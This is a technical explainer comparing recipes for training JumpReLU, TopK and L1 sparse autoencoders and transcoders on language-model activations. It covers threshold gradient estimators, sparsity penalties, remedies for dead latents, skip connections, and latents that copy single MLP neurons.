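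Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by considering the average loss over all text. Among millions of tokens, some have pre-activations between 0.80 and 0.81, and raising the threshold switches the latent off on those. The average loss therefore changes smoothly, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

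Here $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common tokens at the threshold are. The term with $I_i$ is the reconstruction error added by switching the latent off on such a token, and λ is the penalty avoided. Gradient descent lowers the threshold if the added error is greater than λ, so that the latent fires more often, and raises it if the added error is smaller.

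In the one-latent example from the previous section, switching the latent off at the threshold adds an error of $\theta^2$, so the bracket becomes $\theta^2 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, training raises a threshold of 0.8 and lowers a threshold of 1.2, and both settle at 1. This matches the cutoff of $\sqrt{\lambda}$ found by comparing the two losses directly.

A batch almost never contains a token exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used tokens near it. They chose a narrow window of width ε, called the bandwidth, centered on the threshold, and estimated the derivative from a batch of *N* tokens as

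$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\text{tokens with } |z_i - \theta_i| < \varepsilon/2} (I_i - \lambda)$$

This is their straight-through estimator. In code, it replaces the derivative of the jump, which is zero everywhere except at one point, with a rectangle of width ε and height 1/ε.

As an example, suppose five tokens have pre-activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.72, 0.86 and 2.5, the threshold is 0.8, the bandwidth is 0.2 and λ = 1. Only 0.72 and 0.86 fall in the window from 0.7 to 0.9. At 0.72 the latent is off and the reconstruction is missing the full 0.72, so $I$ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.72 = 1.15 and the token contributes $I$ − λ = 0.15. At 0.86 the latent is on and nothing is missing, so $I$ is 0 and the token contributes −1. Dividing the sum, −0.85, by *N*ε = 5 × 0.2 = 1 gives an estimated derivative of −0.85, so gradient descent raises the threshold.

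A wide window biases the estimate by including tokens unlike those at the threshold, while a narrow one makes the estimate noisy because it contains few tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried various bandwidths and settled on 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post announcing the method, the team wrote that hardly any activations in a batch of 4,096 tokens fall within a window this narrow. Training worked anyway, perhaps because each step moves a threshold so little that the noise averages out. Larger batches, momentum and replacing the rectangular window with smoother shapes made little difference. The team suspected that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but had no reliable way to adapt it during training.

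This recipe applies the estimated gradient only to the thresholds. The team also tried substitute gradients for the other parameters, but this worked less well.

### Google DeepMind's recipe and Anthropic's

Rajamanoharan and colleagues work at Google DeepMind. Six months after their paper, a second JumpReLU recipe appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes. Its loss is

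$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i \lVert d_i \rVert\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \max(\theta_i - z_i,\, 0)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The second term, the tanh penalty, includes each decoder vector's length, so the lengths do not need to be fixed. The third, the pre-activation loss, acts on latents that do not fire.

| | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
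|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | Number of active latents | Sum of tanh terms, with *c* = 4 |
| What the penalty trains | Thresholds only | All parameters that affect the latents' activations and decoder lengths |
| Scale of the inputs | Mean squared length of 1 | Mean length of √*n*, for inputs with *n* dimensions |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | About 1.1 (a logarithm of 0.1) |
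| Sparsity coefficient | Rises over the first 10,000 steps, about 40 million tokens | Rises linearly from zero over all of training |
| Learning rate | 0.00007 | 0.0002 by default, falling to zero over the last 20% of training |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Loss on inactive latents | None | Pre-activation loss, with a coefficient of 0.000003 |

DeepMind's and Anthropic's bandwidths are on different scales. For inputs with 2,500 dimensions, √*n* is 50, so DeepMind's 0.001 corresponds to 0.05 on Anthropic's scale, and Anthropic's window is still 40 times as wide. With a threshold of 1.1, the window extends from 0.1 to 2.1. The wider window lets far more tokens contribute to each threshold's gradient, but it makes the gradient estimate more biased.

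In Anthropic's formulas, the straight-through estimator's pseudo-derivative applies only to the threshold, although Anthropic describes its main change as letting the gradient flow through the estimator to all parameters. The derivative with respect to the pre-activation is the ordinary one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below, as in DeepMind's code. The encoder's gradients differ because Anthropic's tanh penalty changes when an active latent's activation changes slightly, whereas DeepMind's L0 penalty does not. The tanh penalty therefore trains the encoder as well as the threshold.

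For a decoder vector of length 1 and *c* = 4, the penalties compare as follows, with all coefficients set to 1.

| Activation | L1 penalty | L0 penalty | tanh penalty | Slope of the tanh penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.38 | 3.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The slope of a penalty causes shrinkage, and an L1 penalty has the same slope at every activation. The tanh penalty is steep for weak activations and almost flat for strong ones, so it hardly shrinks the strong ones. With a threshold near 1.1, the weak activations are already zero, and the penalty is close to a count of the active latents.

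Anthropic had tried the tanh penalty before JumpReLU autoencoders appeared and had given it up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that it balanced L0 against the language model's performance better than L1 did, often by a wide margin, but made the latents much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired very often, the most frequent on over 10% of tokens, and changing the penalty's parameters over a wide range did not help. One theory was that L1 suppresses frequent latents because it also penalizes strong activations, but a large enough tanh penalty should then have removed them too, and it did not. Anthropic did not report in 2025 whether combining the tanh penalty with JumpReLU had solved this, so it is worth checking how often the latents fire when using both.

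Anthropic gives the final value of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda_S$ as "around 10" in one paragraph and recommends 20 as a default in another. Both are only starting points, because L0 also depends on the data and the dictionary. Anthropic cautions that it did not test each of its choices separately.

### Which recipe is easier to train

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used Anthropic's recipe to compare JumpReLU with BatchTopK. A companion post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, gives the practical reasons for this choice. DeepMind's recipe had needed about 2 billion tokens to train successfully, and for the first billion or more, L0 barely fell and raising the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect. Anthropic's recipe needed fewer tokens, and L0 responded to the coefficient as it does with an L1 penalty. Anthropic's recipe also worked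 on toy models, where DeepMind's never had.

The slow start is consistent with DeepMind's good results, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 8 billion tokens. Small training steps may be part of the cause of the slow start. Their code trains the logarithm of each threshold to keep thresholds positive, and their optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients so that a parameter drifts by at most about the learning rate per step. A tenfold rise in a threshold raises its logarithm by 2.3, which takes at least 33,000 steps, or 135 million tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00007. Noisy gradients make it slower. Thresholds that start at 0.001 may have to rise more than tenfold before they remove many latents. Anthropic's thresholds start much higher, and its learning rate is nearly three times as large.

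The toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on it, and L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of $\lambda_S$. The companion post describes this as snapping to the correct L0, and adds that L1 autoencoders do it more consistently. This is probably because a well-trained latent in a toy model has high pre-activations when its feature is present and low ones when it is absent, with few in between. Any threshold in that gap gives the same L0. Latents trained on language models seldom have such a clean gap, so their L0 is less likely to be as stable.

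Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens for each. They tested them with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a property of the text from a few latents. The two kinds behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a separate threshold for each latent helps when a single threshold would be too low for some latents and too high for others.

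That experiment supports using JumpReLU with Anthropic's recipe over BatchTopK. The case against DeepMind's recipe is based on one practitioner's experience, not on published runs comparing the two recipes. That experience also doesn't show whether the wider window, the penalty, the higher starting thresholds or the loss on inactive latents makes training easier. It is still a good reason to try Anthropic's recipe first when the token budget is small, and the widely used library SAELens now includes that recipe.

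### Aiming for a chosen L0

Neither penalty so far contains a target, but the straight-through estimator can train thresholds with any penalty that depends on L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed this with

$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0}{L^*} - 1\right)^2$$

where $L^*$ is the target. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with λ = 1, their autoencoders ended close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

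For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a rescaled version, the quadratic L0 penalty:

$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L^*}\, (L_0 - L^*)^2, \qquad \text{slope} = 4\lambda\, \frac{L_0 - L^*}{L^*}$$

The slope is the amount by which the penalty rises for each additional active latent. For a given λ, it depends only on the relative distance between L0 and the target, so it is the same for an autoencoder with twice its target L0 whether the target is 10 or 150. In the 2024 version, the slope at a given relative distance was shallower for larger targets.

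With a target of 50, the linear and quadratic penalties compare as follows.

| L0 | Linear penalty | Slope | Quadratic penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200λ | λ | 900λ | 12λ |
| 100 | 100λ | λ | 100λ | 4λ |
| 62.5 | 62.5λ | λ | 6.25λ | λ |
| 55 | 55λ | λ | λ | 0.4λ |
| 50 | 50λ | λ | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40λ | λ | 4λ | −0.8λ |

McDougall and colleagues write that the gradient of the quadratic penalty roughly matches that of the linear penalty at twice the target L0. In fact, both penalties equal 100λ there, but the quadratic penalty's gradient is four times as large. The gradients match at 1.25 times the target. Switching from the linear to the quadratic penalty without changing λ therefore gives a much stronger push toward sparsity early in training, when L0 is high, and a weaker one near the end.

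The penalty has zero slope at the target, but the reconstruction error usually still falls a little with each additional active latent. Training therefore settles slightly above the target, where the two slopes balance. For example, if one more active latent would reduce the error by 0.4λ, an autoencoder with a target of 50 settles at an L0 of 55. A larger λ narrows the gap. The gap was small in the 2024 test, but Zhuo and colleagues found that L0 stalled well above its target in a cross-layer transcoder.

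Both papers give the penalty for a single token. Taken literally, this also discourages differences between tokens. With a target of 50, a token with 20 active latents and another with 80 each incur a penalty of 36λ, even though their average is exactly on target. Applying the formula to the average L0 of a batch containing just these two tokens would give zero. The choice between the two versions matters to anyone reimplementing the penalty, because letting L0 vary between tokens is one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK.

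Training thresholds this way can also remove the very frequent latents that JumpReLU tends to produce. A latent's frequency is its contribution to L0 averaged over a batch, so the same estimator can be used for a penalty on frequency. McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty on latents that fire too often. With an aggressive setting, it eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

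### Why latents die and how to revive them

A latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error while it is off, so one that is off on every token cannot learn. In the very wide L1 autoencoders of *Towards Monosemanticity*, most latents fired extremely rarely. Anthropic later suggested that the L1 penalty kills such latents before they learn a useful decoder vector. On this account, whenever one of them fired, the penalty and the reconstruction error both pushed its activation down, so training shrank its useful encoder weights and made it fire even less.

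Early remedies included resampling, which reinitializes dead latents at intervals during training. But in the DeepMind comparison, gated autoencoders with their original loss had about 40% dead latents at layer 20 despite resampling.

For TopK, Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a task of their own. It works in four steps:

1. Mark every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens as dead.
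2. Compute the error that the live latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the dead latents with the highest pre-activations on the token, typically 512 of them, and use them to predict that error as $\hat{e}$.
4. Add $\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$ to the loss, with a weight of 1/32.

Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the live latents reconstruct (3, 0), so the error is (0, 1). A dead latent has a pre-activation of 0.5 and a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.8), so it predicts an error of (0.3, 0.4). Adding this prediction to the reconstruction lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.45. Gradient descent will raise the activation toward 0.8, the best value for this decoder vector, and turn the decoder vector toward (0, 1), the direction that the dictionary has missed. Once the latent's pre-activation is high enough to reach the top *k*, it contributes to the ordinary reconstruction.

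The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to training compute because the encoder has already computed the pre-activations. Gao and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and *k* = 32, together with tied initialization, in which each encoder vector starts parallel to its decoder vector. The two measures together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. With either or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. The exact settings mattered little, but the auxiliary loss occasionally took invalid values in very large runs, and Gao and colleagues replaced these with zero to keep training from collapsing.

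Anthropic's pre-activation loss is simpler. For each latent whose pre-activation is below its threshold, it adds the distance between the two, multiplied by the decoder vector's length and by $\lambda_P$. Training then raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold until the latent fires. Anthropic's published formula uses the activation $f_i$ instead of the pre-activation $z_i$, although the loss is named after the pre-activation. Because $f_i$ is zero for every inactive latent, the loss as published would lower thresholds but have no effect on the encoder.

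The coefficient is only 0.000003 because the loss acts on nearly every latent on nearly every token. A latent that fires on one token in 1,000 accumulates a total push of only 0.003 between firings, while one that fires once in a million tokens accumulates 3. The loss therefore has little effect on common latents and a larger effect on rarer ones, so there is no need to define which latents are dead.

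The auxiliary loss trains a dead latent on the remaining reconstruction error, which is specific to each token. The pre-activation loss instead moves the latent's encoder vector toward the average input and raises its bias, regardless of which features the dictionary is missing. This can make the latent fire again, but the reconstruction error then has to train it to represent something useful. Anthropic calls the pre-activation loss extremely helpful, and also initializes the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, which gives every latent some gradient from the start.

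Neither remedy fully prevents dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK autoencoders, despite the auxiliary loss. The problem was worse in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Many of these latents did still fire, though rarely, and the paper suggests that they had settled into poor solutions. A modified auxiliary loss reduced the problem in the Matryoshka autoencoders.

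Zhuo and colleagues used both remedies in cross-layer transcoders. With JumpReLU, a quadratic L0 penalty and the pre-activation loss at Anthropic's coefficient, 41.2% of latents died, compared with about 3% with TopK variants and the auxiliary loss. Because the activation function changed along with the remedy, this does not show that the auxiliary loss is the better remedy. Zhuo and colleagues attribute many of the deaths to L0 falling too fast, and they had to tune λ over repeated runs to make it fall gradually.

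Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have separate evidence for starting with a high L0. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on their toy model, lowering L0 from 20 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and holding it there for another 5,000. These autoencoders learned the right features. Those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 on the same schedule still had many wrong latents at the end. An autoencoder with too few active latents can lower its error by mixing correlated features into one latent, and it does not fully undo this mixing when L0 rises.

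### What Gemma Scope 2 kept and changed

McDougall and colleagues reused several of these settings in Gemma Scope 2, for which they trained autoencoders, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries on models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They report a bandwidth of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.00007 for all training runs, the same values that Rajamanoharan and colleagues had used for autoencoders alone. They also kept the batch size of 4,096 and the starting threshold of 0.001, but raised λ from zero over 50,000 steps (about 205 million tokens) instead of 10,000.

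Scaling the activations makes these shared values possible. Raw activations can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, so without scaling, a bandwidth of 0.001 would have a different effect at each layer. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the activations by a constant to give them a mean squared length of 1, and for multi-layer dictionaries they did this separately for each layer. The shared values worked across dictionary types in their release, but they did not report comparisons with other bandwidths or learning rates for each type, so other values might work better for some types.

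McDougall and colleagues initialized the multi-layer dictionaries (weakly causal crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders) differently, because training them from random weights takes a lot of compute. They started from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Joining these together produced many duplicates, because dictionaries at different layers had latents for the same concept. To avoid this, they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector.

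A dictionary assembled in this way starts with more active latents than its final target allows. Imposing that target at once would have made training unstable, so McDougall and colleagues set the first target to the sum of the chosen latents' L0 values in their single-layer dictionaries and lowered it to the final one over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, which suggests that the single-layer latents were good approximations of what the crosscoder had to learn.

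McDougall and colleagues are inconsistent about how they trained these multi-layer dictionaries. They write that the release contains only JumpReLU models, but also that they typically trained multi-layer models with BatchTopK for efficiency and then converted them to JumpReLU. If they did this for the released models, training would still have started at a high L0 and lowered it gradually, but it would not have used the bandwidth or the quadratic penalty.

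## Moving the objective to a transcoder for a single layer

A per-layer transcoder differs from an autoencoder only in its target, which is an MLP's output. Sparsity penalties and activation functions act on the latents, so they do not depend directly on the target. Other parts of autoencoder practice assume that the input and the target are the same vector.

### Initialization, biases and scale

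*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a transcoder's encoder vectors lie in the MLP's input space and its decoder vectors in the output space. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, so a researcher could still initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but this no longer helps. In an autoencoder, a latent initialized this way detects a direction and writes the same direction back, which tends to lower the error from the start. A transcoder has to predict the MLP's output instead. If the MLP turns the input (1, 0) into the output (0, 2), a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors are both (1, 0) predicts (1, 0), which raises the squared error from 4 to 5.

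In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU transcoders on Gemma 2 2B the same way they trained autoencoders on MLP outputs, except that they did not initialize the encoder as the decoder's transpose or subtract the decoder bias from the input. Subtracting this bias centers the data in an autoencoder, where it approximates the average input, but in a transcoder it approximates the average output instead.

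Gao and colleagues found that parallel encoder and decoder vectors help prevent dead latents, so giving up the transpose removes a protection against them. Paulo and colleagues instead initialize the decoder to zero. At first, changing an activation has no effect on the prediction, so the encoder gets no gradient from the reconstruction error until the decoder weights move away from zero.

Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders on inputs taken just after a normalization step, where every vector has length √*d* for *d* dimensions. They divided both the input and the target by √*d*, so the inputs have length 1 but the targets can have any length. If decoder vectors have length 1, the activations scale with the target, and the effect of every setting that refers to the activations depends on that scale.

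If the scaled targets have a typical length of 0.1, each latent's contribution is a tenth as large as it would be for targets of length 1, and it removes a hundredth as much squared error. With the same λ, an L0 penalty is effectively 100 times as strong and an L1 penalty 10 times as strong. A JumpReLU bandwidth of 0.001 is also 10 times as wide relative to the activations. Dividing the target by its own constant avoids these changes, and the researcher can multiply the constant back into the decoder after training. TopK has no penalty or threshold to rescale, so it is the easiest mechanism to move to a new target.

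### L1 transcoders compared with autoencoders

Dunefsky and colleagues used the standard 2023 autoencoder recipe, a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and changed only the target. They trained eight autoencoders and transcoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with different values of λ, and compared how much each raised the language model's loss. At a given L0, the transcoders raised it about as much as the autoencoders, or slightly less. They had expected transcoders to do worse, because a transcoder has to account for the MLP's computation as well as describe its result. When they replaced all 12 MLPs with transcoders, the model's loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats, or to 4.06 if they left the first and last MLPs in place.

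They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Transcoders matched or beat autoencoders trained on MLP outputs in every case, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. However, they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for the autoencoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" compares the interpretability of 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, judged without knowing which model each latent came from. A clear pattern was found in 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents, and no pattern in one transcoder latent and four autoencoder latents. For this test, the autoencoder was trained on the MLP's input, because a transcoder's encoder reads that input and a latent's encoder vector alone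 determines when it fires.

Lieberum and colleagues got the opposite result for fidelity. At a fixed L0, their transcoders raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B more than autoencoders on MLP outputs did. They suggested that JumpReLU may help autoencoders more than transcoders, that transcoders may work less well on larger models or on Gemma's gated MLPs, that other training details may favor autoencoders, or that one of the two studies contained an error. The scale of the targets could be one such training detail, since both kinds of dictionary used the same bandwidth.

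### Skip connections

Part of what an MLP computes may be linear, and non-negative latents are a costly way to represent a linear function. Take an MLP with one input and one output that computes

$$y = 0.5x + \max(x - 2,\, 0)$$

On four tokens with inputs of −2, 1, 2 and 3, the outputs are −1, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. A plain transcoder can predict these outputs perfectly with three latents, one for positive inputs, one for negative inputs and one for the bend at 2. One latent is active on each of the first three tokens and two on the last, so L0 is 5/4 = 1.25. If a skip connection with a weight of 0.5 computes the linear part, the transcoder needs only the latent for the bend, which is active on one token, so L0 falls to 0.25.

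In general, the latents of a skip transcoder have to explain only $y - W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, apart from a constant. McDougall and colleagues add that a feature may already exist before the MLP, in which case the MLP only rotates it or passes it on. A skip connection can represent this, which leaves the latents free to represent new or nonlinear structure.

Paulo and colleagues trained autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders with TopK and no auxiliary loss, on 8 billion tokens each. They replaced the MLP with each dictionary and measured the increase in the language model's loss. To measure interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent and tested how well the explanation predicted the latent's activity. In the fuzzing test shown here, the model decides whether highlighted tokens activate the latent.

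| Model | *k* | Fuzzing score: autoencoder | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: autoencoder | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
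| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoders were almost as interpretable as the skip transcoders, but raised the loss more than the autoencoders did. Changing the target therefore accounts for most of the gain in interpretability, and the skip connection accounts for the gain in fidelity. Some of the interpretability gain may come from the encoder's input, however. These autoencoders read the MLP's output, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues gave both kinds of dictionary the same input and found little difference in interpretability.

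The Pythia-160M results are also relevant to Lieberum and colleagues' reversal. Plain transcoders performed worse than autoencoders with both TopK and JumpReLU, but not with L1, which fits the suggestion that newer activation functions help autoencoders more. Pythia-160M is small and has no gated MLPs, so size and gating cannot fully explain the reversal. But one of these transcoders did worse with 64 active latents than with 32, so it may not have trained well. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also uses skip transcoders because plain ones sometimes reconstruct worse than autoencoders.

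McDougall and colleagues trained their Gemma 3 transcoders with JumpReLU and the quadratic L0 penalty, and found that adding skip connections lowered FVU at equal L0. The benefit therefore does not depend on TopK. Comparing at equal L0 somewhat favors skip transcoders, because L0 does not count the linear path, which is active on every token. For Gemma 2 2B, the skip matrix has about 5 million weights, under 1% of the 604 million in a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The main drawback of skip connections is that they complicate interpretation, because a latent can also affect later ones through the skip matrices of the layers between them. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of those matrices to future work.

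### Latents that copy single neurons

Dictionaries are supposed to find better units than the MLP's own neurons. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reported that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They studied models with gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i, \qquad g_i = W^{(i)}_{\text{gate}}\, x, \qquad u_i = W^{(i)}_{\text{up}}\, x$$

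Here σ is the MLP's own nonlinearity. When such a neuron is strongly active, $g_i$ is usually positive, while $u_i$ can have either sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that the neuron then responds mainly to the direction $W_{\text{up}} + W_{\text{gate}}$ if its activation is positive, and to $W_{\text{up}} - W_{\text{gate}}$ if it is negative. They therefore treated each neuron as two units, each with one input direction and one output direction.

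They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors have cosine similarities above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the input and output directions of the same neuron, respectively. Suppose a neuron has an up vector of (1, 0) and a gate vector of (0, 1), so its positive input direction is (1, 1). A latent with an encoder vector of (0.9, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.96 with that direction. If its decoder vector has a similarity of 0.65 with the neuron's output direction, the latent counts as a neuron feature at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7.

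They measured this in 13 released dictionaries, two of which are cross-layer transcoders. The table gives some results for per-layer transcoders two-thirds of the way through each model, at a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Activation function | Latents | L0 | Copies, share of dictionary | Copies, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 45 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
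| Gemma 3 4B | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 47 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | JumpReLU | 262,000 | 41 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | JumpReLU | 164,000 | 35 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 32,000 | 52 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 131,000 | 53 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Copies make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because on average they fire over ten times as often as other latents. They are common under both activation functions, but these figures cannot show which function produces more, because the models, dictionary widths and training methods also differ.

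Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained their own transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using one codebase for TopK and another for JumpReLU. Both used batches of 32,768 tokens. For TopK, *k* fell from 256 to 32 between steps 1,500 and 10,000 of a 15,000-step run, with a learning rate of 0.01 and the Dion optimizer. For JumpReLU, they followed Anthropic's recipe, including its learning rate, bandwidth and tanh penalty, with 400 million tokens and a sparsity coefficient that rose to 10.

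They set the coefficient of the pre-activation loss to 0.00003, ten times the 0.000003 in Anthropic's note, and do not explain the change. At this value, a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens gets as much total push between firings as one that fires once in a million under Anthropic's setting. This could keep many more rare latents alive, so anyone copying the recipe should check which value it uses.

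The JumpReLU codebase could also train TopK transcoders, which allows a closer comparison. These results are for about 262,000 latents and a threshold of 0.7.

| | TopK, main codebase | TopK, JumpReLU codebase | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 64 | 64 | About 30 |
| Live latents | 259,000 | 83,000 | 202,000 |
| Copies of neurons | 14,000 | 14,000 | 13,000 |
| Copies, share of activations | About 20% | About 29% | About 47% |
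| Latents that recur with another random seed | 21,000 | 28,000 | 67,000 |

JumpReLU and TopK learned almost the same number of copies. JumpReLU's 47% of an L0 of 30 is about 14 copies per token, and TopK's 29% of 64 is about 19. JumpReLU's share is higher because it activates far fewer other latents. Its lower L0 may not explain the higher share, though, since among the TopK transcoders a smaller *k* went with a smaller share of copies. A TopK run with *k* = 30 would help to settle this if it used the same codebase, because the two TopK columns show that the codebase also matters.

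Recurrence matters because a latent that appears with only one random seed may be an accident of training. In the TopK transcoders from the main codebase, most recurring latents were copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that little else in a transcoder is stable. This is much less true of JumpReLU, where at least 54,000 of the 67,000 recurring latents were not copies. But JumpReLU's advantage could come entirely from keeping more latents alive. In the codebase used for both functions, the number of recurring latents was about a third of the number of live latents under each function.

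TopK latents that were not copies also tended to stay close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between the trained and initial encoder vectors. In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same initial scale, most live latents moved much further. Some of that movement may come from the pre-activation loss rather than from learning anything useful.

To test whether latents reflect the MLP's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. At layer 22, a JumpReLU transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run this test on TopK transcoders. The test covers only small changes to the input, so the other latents could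 still matter when a researcher switches them off entirely.

Those latents do find concepts that single neurons miss. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best detected it. The text that most activated that unit contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, and in no cases for the model's neurons.

TopK and JumpReLU produce about as many copies as each other, so copying is not a reason to choose TopK. It is more a reason to be wary of narrow dictionaries. In the main codebase, the copies' share of activations roughly halved as the dictionary grew from 32,000 to 1 million latents, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP. The change of target does not cause the copying, since they found the same pattern in TopK autoencoders trained on MLP outputs,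 where copies made up 4.4% of latents and 19.2% of activations at a looser threshold of 0.5.

The encoder can also be initialized from the MLP's neurons instead of the transpose. Shabalin and Piotrowski set each encoder vector to the input direction of a random neuron, with a little noise, and set the decoder to zero. Training reached the same loss sooner, and fewer latents died in sparse transcoders. But the latents stayed near the neurons, and the share with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%. This initialization is therefore better for building a faithful replacement for the MLP than for finding new units.

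Another of their results makes FVU weaker evidence for skip connections. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a linear map to correct the output. This changed the language model's predictions less than transcoders did, despite a higher FVU. Adding a skip connection lowered the FVU but did not bring the predictions closer to the original model's. Paulo and colleagues' measurements of the language model's loss are therefore better evidence for skip connections than the FVU curves for Gemma 3.

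### Which sparsity mechanisms transferred

All four main mechanisms work in transcoders with their formulas unchanged. L1 remains in use, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applied it to 7-billion-parameter models with five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01. BatchTopK also works with training targets other than the MLP's output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trained BatchTopK transcoders, with *k* set to 8, 16 or 32, to match the language model's final predictions.

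The remedies for dead latents also carry over to transcoders. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss needs only a remaining error to work on, and a transcoder has one in its output space. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used this loss for TopK transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the loss's original weight and the same definition of a dead latent. The project had to remove the marker at the beginning of each text because the marker made training unstable. The paper also describes the target as the residual stream after the MLP, which includes the MLP's input. A transcoder with this target must use latents just to copy the input forward unless it has a skip connection.

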